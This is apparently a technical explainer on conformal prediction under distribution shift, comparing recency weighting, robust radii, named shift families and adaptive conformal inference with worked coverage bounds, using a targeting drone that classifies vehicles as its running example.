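Barber and colleagues tested weights that fall by 1% per step on simulated data with 2,000 time points and on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999. The sets were intervals from linear regression, as in the airfoil test, but they refitted the model for every prediction instead of keeping a separate calibration set. The table gives coverage for a 90% target, with average interval width in brackets.

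| Data | No weights | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no change | 0.900 (3.31) | 0.907 (3.39) | 0.907 (3.42) |
| Simulated, two sudden changes | 0.835 (5.99) | 0.884 (6.83) | 0.906 (4.13) |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 0.838 (3.73) | 0.888 (4.29) | 0.907 (3.45) |
| Electricity | 0.852 (0.565) | 0.890 (0.606) | 0.893 (0.527) |

Weighting the threshold restored most of the lost coverage but widened the intervals. Also fitting the model to recent data made the intervals narrower than the unweighted ones in all three cases with change. For the drone, this suggests also retraining the network on recent images, separate from those used to set the threshold.

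The averages over sudden changes look better than the theory because they include long stretches without change. The simulated data changed only twice, so the weights had 500 to 1,000 steps to recover after each change.

Weights can also depend on similarity instead of age. In another test, Barber and colleagues calibrated on American counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in the Democratic vote everywhere else in 2020, giving more weight to counties that had resembled the target county in 2016. Coverage rose from 74% to 82%, and to 84% with a weighted model, but stayed below the 90% target. This test is closer to a move between theatres than the electricity test is, and its result is less reassuring.

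### Preparing for any change up to a chosen size

A drone without recent labels can instead use a higher threshold from the start. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) choose a radius r and build prediction sets that keep their coverage for every distribution within r of the calibration data. One distance they use is the chi-square divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1.

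An ordinary threshold at level β covers a share β of the calibration scores. To find the worst case, we look for the change that lowers coverage furthest without leaving the radius. It shrinks the probability of every covered score by the same factor and raises that of every missed score by the same factor, because uneven changes would use up more of the radius. This gives a worst-case coverage of

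β − √(2rβ(1 − β)).

The system picks the β for which this equals 0.9 and uses the β quantile of the old scores as its threshold. The rest of split conformal prediction stays the same, apart from a small correction for the finite number of images.

| Radius r | Worst case for the ordinary 90% threshold | Level β needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86% | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 97.3% |
| 1 | 48% | 99.5% |

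The January snow cut coverage to 77%, so its radius must be at least about 0.1. In an archive of 1,000 images, a radius of r = 1 puts the threshold at about the fourth-highest score.

The protection holds whatever caused the scores to change, so it isn't limited to covariate shift. It covers snow, more tanks and some kinds of deception, as long as the scores stay within the radius. But every such radius excludes scores that calibration could never have produced. If a truck with a plywood turret gives the label "truck" a worse score than any true label had in calibration, no choice of r will put "truck" in the prediction set.

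*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a different distance that allows for this. It lets every score change a little and a small share of scores change by any amount. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, explains that the threshold then rises in two steps. If up to 5% of looks may change arbitrarily, the system takes the 95% quantile instead of the 90% quantile. It then adds the most that a small disturbance, such as slight blur, can change a score. For example, if the 95% quantile is 0.92 and blur can add 0.03, the threshold is 0.95. If decoys may affect more than 10% of looks, the required level exceeds 100% and the system must list every label.

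### Where the radius comes from

Whoever builds the system has to assume the radius. Cauchois and colleagues offer a way to estimate it, which they call heuristic. They search the calibration data for the group of similar inputs with the worst coverage, ignoring groups below a minimum size, such as a third of the data. They then raise the threshold until that group reaches the target coverage and convert the result into a radius. Their reasoning is that future data may differ from the average about as much as parts of the present data do.

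This worked fairly well on photographs. On ImageNet-V2, ordinary sets covered 80% against a 90% target, and on a similar remake of CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark of small images, they covered 88% against 95%. The robust sets covered more on both and were not much larger. But an archive with no snow can't show how badly the network handles snow, so the estimate is least reliable when a unit meets conditions missing from the archive.

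A radius that is too small still gives partial protection. If a team assumes 0.01 and the truth is 0.1, the formula guarantees 82% coverage, compared with 77% if the team assumes no change. Real losses can also be milder than the worst case. Cauchois and colleagues assumed 0.01 on nine sets of tabular data with artificial shifts. Average coverage stayed above the target on airfoil data whose divergence was 3.65.

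Another way to define the radius is with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values have to move to turn one distribution into another. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses a radius large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, given a limited sample. This accounts for having too few images from the present, and a larger sample allows a smaller radius, but it doesn't help a team decide how different next winter's images will be.

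### Naming the possible changes

A team may know that January could bring snow without knowing how much. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that uses this kind of knowledge. The user names a family of covariate shifts, and the method guarantees 90% coverage under all of them at once.

If the family consists of all mixes of summer and snow, the method sets a separate threshold for each condition. With 900 summer images and 100 snow images, the thresholds are the 811th lowest summer score and the 91st lowest snow score. In the running example, the summer threshold is at most 0.85, the old threshold, and the snow threshold is above 0.95, so the lists grow only for snow. Coverage is at least 90% in both conditions, so it is at least 90% in any mix of them, even if a team expects 60% snow and gets 80%.

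Suppose the team chooses groups that overlap: summer, snow, forest and open ground. The threshold for a look is then the sum of one number for its season and one for its terrain. Quantile regression finds these numbers by minimizing a total penalty, which adds 0.9 for each unit by which a score exceeds its threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. At the minimum, about 10% of the scores in each group lie above their thresholds. The fit is repeated for each candidate label, each time including the new look with that label's score. This treats the new look the same way as the calibration images, so the 90% coverage applies to it too.

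The guarantee then holds for snow and for forest, but not for snowy forest unless the team makes that a group too. Adding groups makes the lists longer. If no two scores are equal, coverage in a group exceeds 90% by at most the number of groups divided by the product of (n + 1) and the group's share of the data. For snow, with four groups, that is 4 / (1,001 × 0.1), or about 4 percentage points. For marshland, with one image in 1,000, the formula gives no useful upper limit, and if marshland is its own group, the system lists all six labels there.

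Gibbs and colleagues also allow families of shifts too large to list, such as every smooth reweighting of the inputs. Exact coverage is then impossible, but the fit gives an estimate of the coverage under each shift. In a test on crime rates in American communities, their prediction sets reached the target coverage under shifts towards each of four racial groups, while ordinary sets did not. For features outside the exact guarantee, the estimated coverage was too low in communities with many older people. A drone team could use the same method before a deployment to look for terrain where coverage would be too low, using only its old labels.

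*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that users typically don't know the right family. It also reports that the method's prediction sets were much larger than optimal in the paper's own experiments, partly because the method's guarantee is stronger. The original method handles only covariate shift, so it can't handle decoys. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends it to families in which inputs and labels change together. A team could then include "more tanks in the snow", but only if it had thought of that change beforehand.

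### What each method needs beforehand

| Method | Choice made in advance | New labels | Changes it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency weights | How fast the weights fall | A steady supply | Slow drift of any kind |
| Sets for a chosen radius | The radius | None | Any change within the radius |
| Sets for a named family | The groups or reweightings | None, but old labels for every group | Any mix of the named conditions |

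Recency weights require the least advance knowledge of the change. Barber and colleagues point out that a user can choose sensible weights with only a rough idea of how the data will change, without knowing the rate of drift. The size of the coverage loss still depends on that rate, and the labels have to be recent, which is difficult in the field. If labels arrive 200 looks late, the largest loss for ε = 0.0001 grows from 0.02 to about 0.06.

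The other two methods work from the first look in a new theatre, but nobody can verify the radius or the family in advance. Unlabelled images may reveal a terrain the team forgot to name, but they can't show whether tanks in snow are as easy to recognise this year as last year.

Naming the seasons seems better for a change that recurs every year, because the lists get longer only where the network performs poorly. A radius makes more sense for changes that nobody can describe, though it lengthens the lists everywhere. If the change may be large, sudden and of an unknown kind, Barber and Tibshirani see only a weaker guarantee left, that online methods can keep coverage at the target on average over a stream of looks.

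## How does adaptive conformal inference work, and why does it hold for any sequence?

The simplest of these online methods, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), adjusts only one number, the error level that sets the threshold. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) change this level slightly after each outcome shows whether the last prediction set contained the true value.

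### One number that moves after every look

Besides the target miss rate α, here still 0.1, the system keeps a working level αₜ for look t, which normally starts at 0.1. It sets the threshold as split conformal prediction does, but with αₜ in place of α. Once it learns whether the set contained the true label (a hit) or not (a miss), it updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. The step size γ controls how far the level moves. A hit raises the level by γα, and a miss lowers it by γ(1 − α). With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the level goes up by 0.0005 after a hit and down by 0.0045 after a miss. A lower level means a higher threshold and longer lists. One miss cancels nine hits, so the level holds steady only when about one look in ten is a miss.

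Take the archive of 1,000 calibration images, whose 901st lowest score is 0.85. Five looks at tanks in the snow might go like this:

| Look | Working level | Calibration score used as threshold | Softmax value needed | Softmax value for "tank" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 901st | 0.150 | 0.11 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 906th | 0.143 | 0.08 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.0910 | 910th | 0.137 | 0.14 | Hit |
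| 4 | 0.0915 | 910th | 0.137 | 0.62 | Hit |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 909th | 0.139 | 0.33 | Hit |

The third tank is listed only because the two misses before it lowered the threshold from 0.150 to 0.137. Each miss lowers the level only slightly, so starting from 0.1, it takes 23 misses in a row to push the level below zero, to −0.0035. The system must then list all six labels. A level above 1 gives an empty list.

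### Why the average comes out right

The proof needs little more than addition.

1. The level never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level could get below −γ only by falling again after it had already passed zero. But below zero the system lists every label, which makes a miss impossible, so the next step is upwards. Above 1 the list is empty, which makes a miss certain, so the next step is downwards.
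2. Add up the updates over T looks. Every look contributes γα, and every miss also takes away γ, so the level changes in total by γ × (αT − number of misses). Rearranged, the number of misses minus αT equals the starting level minus the final level, divided by γ.
3. The starting level α₁ lies between 0 and 1, and the final level lies in the range from step 1. They can therefore differ by at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ. Dividing by γ gives the largest possible error in the number of misses, and dividing by T turns this into a rate.

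The share of misses over T looks is therefore within

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

of α. For the drone this is 0.905 / 0.005 = 181, divided by T. After 10,000 looks the miss rate must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%, although the limit is far too wide to say much about a short mission.

The proof doesn't depend on how the system turns a level into a threshold, as long as the system lists everything when the level is below 0 and nothing when it is above 1. A team can therefore retrain the network, replace the calibration images or add recency weights at any point without losing the guarantee.

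Angelopoulos and colleagues present a version that adjusts the threshold directly, raising it after a miss and lowering it after a hit. If scores lie between 0 and B and the step size is η, the miss rate over T steps stays within (B + η) / (ηT) of α, by almost the same argument.

### Why an opponent can't break the proof

ACI guarantees long-run coverage, the fraction of hits in the one sequence that actually occurred, whereas split conformal prediction guarantees a probability. The proof uses only arithmetic on that sequence, so it holds whether the objects come from a random process, a fixed script or an enemy commander. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) reuses the proof and notes that it doesn't require exchangeability, stationarity or any assumption about distributions.

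Suppose the enemy sees every list the drone produces and then decides what to show it next. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) calls this kind of opponent adaptive. Principato and Stoltz (2025), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, describe the procedure as a repeated game in which the system picks a level, the opponent picks the outcome, and the system then sees a hit or a miss. In the worst case, the opponent can choose a hit or a miss whenever the list contains some labels but not all. The sum in step 2 is still correct, because it holds for every pattern of hits and misses, including one chosen to do harm. Each miss the enemy causes also lengthens the later lists, until they include every label.

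The enemy can still make the lists useless. If it causes a miss whenever the list leaves out a label, the level drops below zero after 23 looks. The drone then lists all six labels for nine looks, which raises the level until a miss is possible again, and the tenth list is wrong. Coverage settles at 90%, but every ten looks produce nine uninformative lists and one wrong one. The enemy can also choose when the misses happen, because the guarantee applies only to their average rate.

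Other methods share this weakness. Principato and Stoltz cite a 2026 proof by Srinivas that no method can guarantee usefully short prediction sets against an unrestricted opponent. Their own strategy keeps the coverage guarantee and adapts its interval lengths to how predictable the data turn out to be.

### Conditions that are easy to overlook

ACI assumes nothing about the data, but it assumes quite a lot about the system and its feedback.

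The system must receive a hit-or-miss signal after every look. It doesn't need the label itself unless the team also wants to update the calibration set. Gibbs and Candès limit their method to settings where the truth arrives at every step, and they leave delayed or batched labels as an open problem. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) adapts the proof to labels that all arrive with the same delay. If some looks never produce a signal, the sum in step 2 includes only the looks that did. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves this version, but the guarantee covers only the looks with feedback, so a drone that learns the outcome of 1,000 looks out of 10,000 has no guarantee for the other 9,000.

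Some machines get the signal automatically. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) use ACI on a robot arm that predicts its own next state. The next camera images show how far off the prediction was, so a signal arrives at every step. But when a drone labels a vehicle an ambulance, the next video frame usually doesn't show whether the label was right.

The system must also be allowed to list every label. Suppose the operator's screen can show at most three. When the level falls below zero, the drone shows three labels instead of all six and can still miss, so step 1 of the proof fails. If three-label lists miss 20% of looks in bad weather, the miss rate stays at 20% until the weather improves. The level keeps falling by an average of 0.0005 per look, but this has no effect on the lists.

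Cao and Bansal's robot has such a cap, because it accounts for prediction errors only up to a maximum size. Their guarantee therefore allows extra misses and assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, an assumption they acknowledge can fail. With the settings from their hardware tests, the guarantee allows misses on 45% of steps, plus the usual term that shrinks with T, and holds with 75% probability. This is much weaker than the original result, which holds with certainty for any data.

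Limiting the level itself causes a similar problem. *SPLICE* (2026), which describes a method for filling gaps in time series, keeps the level between 0.001 and 0.999 and still states the bound for any data. But its proof adds up the updates as if the limits never reduced any of them.

For example, suppose the drone lists all six labels when its level is zero, but the level can't go below zero. An enemy can then cause a miss on every third look, because each miss returns the level to zero and two hits raise it enough for another miss. Without the limit, the level would have fallen to −0.0035 and needed nine hits to recover.

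Finally, the guarantee requires the true label to be one of the six, and the armed ground robot's is not. If robots make up 5% of looks, ACI may still reach 90% coverage overall by lengthening its lists until they miss only about 5% of the other objects, but the theorem no longer guarantees this. If robots make up more than 10% of looks, 90% coverage is impossible. At 15%, the drone ends up listing all six labels every time and covers 85%.

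Adding a seventh label, "other", restores the proof, because a list of all seven labels then always contains the true one. The guarantee holds even if the network is bad at recognising "other", but the lists will then be longer.

### Choosing the step size

A large γ lets the level follow changes quickly but makes the lists unsteady. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still following the shifts in their data. Larger values also protected against shift, but very small ones worked much like a fixed level.

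In the January snow, the old threshold, with a level of 0.1, covers 77% of looks, and the level has to fall to about 0.03 before coverage returns to 90%. By step 2 of the proof, the number of misses beyond the accepted 10% equals the fall in the level divided by γ. With γ = 0.005, a fall of 0.07 takes 0.07 / 0.005 = 14 extra misses.

| Step size γ | Fall after a miss | Misses in a row, from 0.1, until the list is full | Extra misses while adapting to snow |
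|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.00045 | About 220 | 140 |
| 0.005 | 0.0045 | 23 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 3 | 1.4 |

Gibbs and Candès also work out a simplified case without random noise, in which the excess miss rate shrinks by a constant factor at each step. For the snow with γ = 0.005, the excess shrinks by roughly 1% per look, so it halves about every 70 looks.

The largest step in the table looks best by this measure but would be irritating to use. In the snow, a single miss lowers the level from 0.03 to −0.015, and the drone lists all six labels for the next four looks.

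Angelopoulos and colleagues state that with a constant step, the chance that the next set contains the true label keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1, even when the data are independent and come from one distribution. Small steps should make such extremes very rare. If the steps shrink over time at a suitable rate, coverage converges to 90% in stable conditions, but the method adapts more slowly to a change that comes late.

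Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that such a tight guarantee makes some of this unsteadiness unavoidable. Suppose the threshold is exactly right and each look has a 10% chance of a miss. After 10,000 looks, the number of misses typically differs from 1,000 by about 30 through luck alone, and this spread keeps growing with the number of looks. ACI keeps the number of misses within a fixed distance of the target forever, so it must eventually offset these chance differences, which it can do only by moving the threshold away from the right value.

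A looser guarantee avoids most of this drawback by letting the allowed error in the miss rate shrink like 1/√T instead of 1/T. Gui and colleagues achieve this guarantee by running ordinary split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the number of misses would otherwise leave the allowed range. Other methods tune γ automatically or combine several values of it.

### Coverage at a given moment

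The long-run guarantee doesn't limit the chance of a miss on the next look. Gibbs and Candès have a weaker result about this chance, which, unlike the guarantee, needs a probability model. They assume a hidden Markov model, in which the environment moves between states, such as snow and no snow, and the next state depends only on the current one. Given the states, the looks are independent. They also assume that the scores and the calibration set stay fixed and that the system has run long enough for its starting level not to matter. They don't expect these assumptions to hold exactly in practice.

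Each state has an ideal level, at which the chance of a miss is exactly α. If D is the average change in the ideal level from one look to the next, then the average squared gap between the actual chance of a miss and α is at most

L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2,

where L measures how steeply the chance of a miss rises with the level. The first term reflects slow adaptation and shrinks as γ grows. The second reflects the jitter from the updates and grows with γ. The best compromise is γ = √(2D), so faster-changing conditions call for larger steps.

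Suppose the drone's conditions switch between the old mix of images and the January mix every 5,600 looks on average. The ideal level then moves by 0.07 at each switch, which makes D = 0.0000125 and the best step size 0.005. With L = 2, roughly its value in the snow, the bound is 0.01. Its square root is 0.1, so the typical gap is at most 10 percentage points. This would allow a chance of a miss that was usually near 20%. The gap can be even larger just after a switch, because the average also includes the long stretches between switches.

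A team can't compute the best γ beforehand, because D depends on the changes the team is preparing for. Gibbs and Candès describe the formula as support for the general intuition, and they chose γ = 0.005 by looking at how the level behaved.

### Stock prices and election night

In the first experiment, Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of stocks, measured as the squared change in the opening price. They fitted GARCH, a standard volatility model, to the previous 1,250 trading days, or about five years. They scored each prediction by its error relative to the predicted volatility, took thresholds from the last 1,250 scores, and compared ACI with a version that kept the level at 0.1.

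They examined 12 stocks and indices and averaged coverage over two-year windows. The main text shows four of them, chosen because coverage with the fixed level strayed far from 90%, as it did for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage varied no more than expected if each prediction independently had a 10% chance of missing, and ACI performed well on all 12. However, a two-year average can't show how ACI did in the first days of a crash.

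ACI's coverage swung much more widely when Gibbs and Candès used the plain error as the score instead of the relative error. The plain error grows whenever the market becomes more volatile, so the level has to move much further. For the drone, ACI would have less to correct if the score changed little between summer and snow.

In the second experiment, Gibbs and Candès replayed the 2020 American presidential election with the core of a method that *The Washington Post* had used on election night. The task was to predict Joe Biden's vote in each of about 3,000 counties from the previous result and demographic data such as age, income and education. They ordered the counties by time zone, from Eastern to Hawaiian, and shuffled them within each zone. They began predicting after 500 counties and refitted the model before every prediction.

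With a fixed level, coverage over the most recent 300 counties dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while ACI kept it close to 90% throughout. In the county test by Barber and colleagues, where calibration used only the Eastern zone, weighting by similarity left coverage well short of 90%. The two tests used different models to predict different quantities, so they don't show which method is better. But ACI had an advantage in its test, because it received each county's result before predicting the next one.

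## What is long-run coverage worth over a short mission?

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, ACI keeps the miss rate after T looks within 181/T of 10%. After 100 looks that margin is 181 percentage points, which allows any miss rate. After 1,000 looks it is about 18 points, so up to 28% of the lists may be wrong. The margin shrinks to 2 points only after 9,050 looks. With γ = 0.05 the margin is 19/T and reaches 2 points after 950 looks. But at this γ, three misses in a row push the level below zero, and the drone lists all six labels for the next eight looks.

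### Too many misses and too few

The limit of 181 is large mainly because it also covers too few misses. A very long run of hits could raise the level from 0.1 to 1, leaving 180 fewer misses than the user accepted. Operators mostly worry about too many misses, and the limit on those is much tighter. A miss can happen only when the level is zero or higher, so the level never drops below −0.0045. It starts at 0.1, so it can fall by at most 0.1045, and dividing by γ gives a limit of 20.9 misses beyond the accepted 10%. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) gives the same limit, rounded up to 21.

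The table compares this worst case with the drone's expected results in the January snow, where a fixed threshold misses 23% of looks. The expected numbers are rough, especially for the larger step, because they come from Gibbs and Candès's simplified case without random noise.

| Looks | Accepted misses | Worst case, γ = 0.005 | Worst case, γ = 0.05 | Snow, γ = 0.005 | Snow, γ = 0.05 | Snow, fixed threshold |
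|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 12 | 18.5 | 11.4 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 120 | 102 | 114 | 101 | 230 |

Over 20 looks, ACI with the small step is barely better than a fixed threshold, and its guarantee would hold even if every list were wrong. Over 1,000 looks, it removes nearly all the excess misses. The worst case is 23 misses in a row followed by one miss in every ten looks, which requires an unlucky or hostile start. Gibbs and Candès consider their bound roughly tight for the period just after the start, because the right level could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

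Assumptions about the data don't help much over short stretches. For their hidden Markov model, Gibbs and Candès also bound the probability that the miss rate strays from its target. Even if changes in the environment contributed nothing to that bound, it would take about 2,950 looks to guarantee a miss rate within 10 percentage points of the target with 95% probability. The bound for arbitrary data gives the same margin with certainty after 1,810 looks. The evidence that ACI behaves well over shorter periods is therefore experimental, and the experiments averaged coverage over 500 trading days or 300 counties.

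A drone that keeps its level between missions can start the next one with room for more misses. After 400 hits in a row over quiet country, the level has risen from 0.1 to 0.3 and the threshold has dropped to the 701st lowest of the 1,000 calibration scores. The next mission can then have 60 misses beyond the accepted share. Capping the level at 0.1 prevents this buildup, so the limit of 20.9 extra misses holds for any stretch of looks, whenever it begins. However, coverage may settle above 90% and the lists may be longer than necessary.

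### Ninety per cent with the lens cap on

A drone that lists all six labels on nine looks and none on the tenth has exactly 90% coverage without using any camera data. Its lists contain 5.4 labels on average. Liu shows that this pattern also satisfies a stricter rule, under which misses may never exceed 10% of the looks so far.

Nobody would field such a system, but it can meet the same coverage guarantee as a good one. The usual fix is to add a second requirement, on set size or on regret. Regret, a measure from online learning, is the total loss from a method's choices minus the total loss from the best single choice in hindsight. For thresholds, the loss is again the quantile-regression penalty, which is 0.9 per unit for a score above the threshold and 0.1 per unit for a score below it.

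Suppose the true labels' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best fixed threshold is then 0.9, with an average penalty of 0.045 per look. The lens-cap drone uses a threshold of 1 for nine looks in every ten and 0 for the other, so its average penalty is 0.09 per look. Its regret is about 45 after 1,000 looks and keeps growing at that rate. A requirement that regret grow more slowly than the number of looks would rule out this drone's method.

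Low regret isn't enough either, because it does not directly imply coverage, as Gui and colleagues note. If every true label scored 0.600 and the threshold stayed at 0.599, the drone's prediction set would leave out the true label every time, yet the regret after 1,000 looks would be only 0.9. A user needs a guarantee on coverage as well as one on regret or set size.

### Short sets when anything can happen

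*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025), the source of the impossibility result that Principato and Stoltz cite, studies interval length directly. Each day, a method picks an interval between 0 and 1 and then receives the value it was supposed to cover. The paper compares the average length of these intervals with the length of the shortest fixed interval that would have reached the target coverage in hindsight.

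An example with a coverage target of 50% shows the difficulty. The drone estimates the distance to an object, with errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first half of the mission, all errors are below 0.01. In the second half, they either spread over the whole scale or shrink below 0.0001. If they spread, the best fixed interval covers the first half and has length 0.01. If they shrink, it covers the second half and has length 0.0001.

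A method that covers the first half will have an average interval length 50 times the best one if the errors then shrink, and so will a method that waits until the second half to cover if the errors then spread. The data from the first half don't indicate which will happen.

Srinivas proves that a method that keeps its intervals within a factor μ of the best fixed length must make more misses than the user accepted, by a factor of the order of log(1/w)/log μ, where w is the smallest interval length that counts. One algorithm achieves a factor of this order. It keeps an interval until that interval would have missed more times over the whole record than the user accepts for the entire mission. It then finds the shortest interval that would have stayed within that limit and widens it by the factor μ. After an initial period, each new interval is much longer than the previous one, so there can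 be only a few replacements.

For μ = 5 and w = 0.01, the constants in the proof allow misses at about ten times the accepted rate α. At α = 0.1, every look could be a miss, so the proof guarantees no coverage. To guarantee 90% coverage, a user would have to set α = 0.01 and accept intervals up to five times as long as the one that covers 99% in hindsight.

The problem is far easier when the data are exchangeable. The same scheme with other settings then matches the best fixed interval length, and its coverage falls short by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√T. But no method can have the best guarantee for both exchangeable data and arbitrary sequences. A method that keeps its intervals reasonably short on every sequence must exceed the accepted number of misses by some factor even on certain stable sequences.

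These theorems are about intervals, so their numbers don't carry over to lists of vehicle types. The effect is probably milder for the six-label drone, since its longest list is only six times as long as a list with one label.

### What it costs to correct for luck

Enforcing average coverage means correcting for luck. Even with a perfect threshold, luck typically shifts the number of misses by about 3 over 100 looks and 30 over 10,000. Two 2026 papers quantify the downside of this correction.

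Gui and colleagues require the miss rate to stay within κ/T^β of the target on every data sequence, so a larger β means a tighter limit. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the number of misses may differ from the target by 5 after 100 looks and by 50 after 10,000. With β = 0.7, it may differ by only 2 and 8, and after 10,000 looks chance alone would usually push the count past the limit. They compare each method with an ideal system that knows the distribution and always has exactly a 10% chance of a miss. The penalty is the number of looks on which one hits and the other misses.

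They prove that the lowest achievable disagreement grows like √T for any β up to 0.5 and like T^β above that. This change at 0.5 is the phase transition in the paper's title. If a campaign is 100 times longer, this minimum grows 10-fold for β = 0.5 and 25-fold for β = 0.7. The disagreement for ACI with shrinking steps grows 50-fold for β = 0.7. In simulations of 250,000 steps, ACI accumulated more disagreement than split conformal prediction with overrides at all three values of β tested. With β = 0.3, the overrides added almost no disagreement.

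Over a short mission, the override method also has a better worst case than ACI with γ = 0.005. With κ and β both at 0.5, it allows at most 15 misses in 100 looks, compared with 30 for ACI. However, it also limits how low the miss rate can go. After 25 hits in a row, the 26th list must be empty, because another hit would make the miss rate too low. An army is very unlikely to accept a targeting aid that withholds its answer because it has been right too often. Gui and colleagues also allow different limits for too many and too few misses, and the looser of the two determines how fast the cost grows. A user can therefore drop the lower limit, which removes the forced empty lists, and keep a strict upper limit without making the cost grow faster.

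Liu studies a strict upper limit of this kind. At every moment, the number of misses may be no more than α times the number of looks so far, rounded down. With α = 0.1, the first nine lists must contain every possible label, since even one miss would break the limit. Liu measures how much larger the lists are than those of the best system without the limit. This increase is unavoidable even when the data are stable and the method knows their distribution.

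How fast the total penalty grows depends on when it is measured. Under certain conditions on how set size varies with coverage, the smallest possible total grows like log T if only the total at a known end date matters. It grows like the cube root of T if the expected total must stay low at every point. It grows like √T if the total is measured at the worst moment of each run, picked in hindsight.

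A simple guard enforces the limit by listing every label whenever another miss would break it. If ordinary lists have exactly a 10% chance of a miss, about 26 of the first 100 lists will be full. Liu simulated this guard on 262,144 predictions of a number between 0 and 1. The extra length added up to about 160 times the length of a full set, so the guard issued a full set roughly 1,300 times, or for 0.5% of the predictions. In a test on Californian house prices, ACI without the guard broke the limit in every run, by up to 12 misses, but never broke it with the guard. The guard lengthened the average interval by 2.9% or 4.1%, depending on the model.

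The limit would therefore make only a small share of the lists useless over a long campaign, but a quarter of them over a short mission. Liu also considers a fixed allowance of misses at the start, which would avoid the nine full lists but give up some of the protection.

### An average can't undo a strike

Suppose ACI misses on the first 23 looks and hits on the next 207, so its coverage over all 230 looks is exactly 90%. If the operator fired relying on the first list and destroyed an ambulance, the 207 later hits raise coverage but don't help the people who were inside.

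The lists that bring average coverage back up may also be ones that nobody would act on. Against an enemy who causes a miss whenever possible, ACI settles into a repeating pattern of nine full lists, which include every possible label, followed by one wrong list. An operator who sensibly ignores full lists would then act only on wrong ones, so coverage would be zero over the looks that can lead to a strike, even though it is 90% over all looks.

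Requiring short intervals can make this worse. In the example from Srinivas, the best fixed interval sacrifices coverage in the half of the mission where errors are large, because covering that half would take a much longer interval. Srinivas points out that an efficient method must sometimes do this. For a weapon, the stretches that lose coverage could easily be the ones with smoke, camouflage and fighting.

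Liu's limit is closer to what a commander would want, since good results later can't make up for too many misses now. One of Liu's examples is an inspection line where every overlooked fault needs an immediate correction, and the number of corrections available grows by one for every ten parts. Unused corrections carry over, but future ones can't be used early. A wrong strike, however, can't be corrected. The limit also permits a miss on the tenth look, which may be the one that leads to a strike.

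No error rate protects an individual target, but a commander choosing between two systems has to compare rates of some kind. The 90% from split conformal prediction is an average over possible calibration sets and looks, but it applies to each look, so the system can't offset misses on some looks with hits on others. ACI can, because it shortens later lists after every hit. For irreversible decisions, the useful figure is the chance of a miss on the looks where someone may fire, and long-run coverage puts no limit on it.

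### Where the average is the right measure

Long-run coverage suits high-volume sorting of imagery much better. Suppose a system sorts 10,000 images a day and sends each one to the analysts responsible for the labels on its list. If the list misses the correct label, the image goes to the wrong desk and someone has to forward it. If the list is longer, more people look at the same image. The workload then depends on the total number of misses and the average list length, and no single image matters much.

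With γ = 0.005, ACI allows at most 1,020 misses on the first day, compared with the 1,000 the user accepted, even if the enemy stages scenes for the camera. Liu's main example, a search tool that returns a shortlist of documents, has the same structure. Leaving out the right document is a nuisance, and a longer shortlist takes more work.

The argument weakens when misses cluster or have serious consequences. A hundred images of one convoy may all go to the wrong desk on the same afternoon, and a misdirected image may be the only one taken of a missile launcher before it moves.

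The same classifier may also serve both purposes. If one image in 500 leads to a strike, the day's 10,000 images produce 20 strikes, and the 1,020 permitted misses could include the images behind all 20. A separate ACI level for strike requests would still allow misses on all 20 with γ = 0.005, but on at most 4 with γ = 0.05. With γ = 0.05, misses on the first three requests would produce full lists for the next eight. An operator should treat a full list as an instruction to hold fire.

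## Can coverage hold in every phase and for every type of target?

If a drone's lists miss 55 of 950 military vehicles and 45 of 50 ambulances, its overall coverage is 90%, but its coverage for ambulances is only 10%. Overall coverage is also 90% if 5% of its lists are wrong over 3,000 looks in a quiet month and 25% are wrong over 1,000 looks in the week of an offensive.

Several successors to ACI are meant to close these gaps. Most of those described here were designed for settings where the true label arrives after every look.

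### Several step sizes at once

The best step size for ACI depends on how fast conditions change, which nobody knows beforehand. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, therefore run several step sizes in parallel. Their method, dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), repeats four steps at every look:

1. Keep eight copies of ACI, each with its own working level. Their step sizes run from 0.001 to 0.128, each double the one before. Use a weighted average of the eight levels for the prediction set.
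2. When the true label arrives, find the highest level at which the list would still have contained it.
3. Give each copy a penalty of 0.9 for each unit by which its level was above this value, which means a miss, or 0.1 for each unit by which it was below, which means a longer list than necessary.
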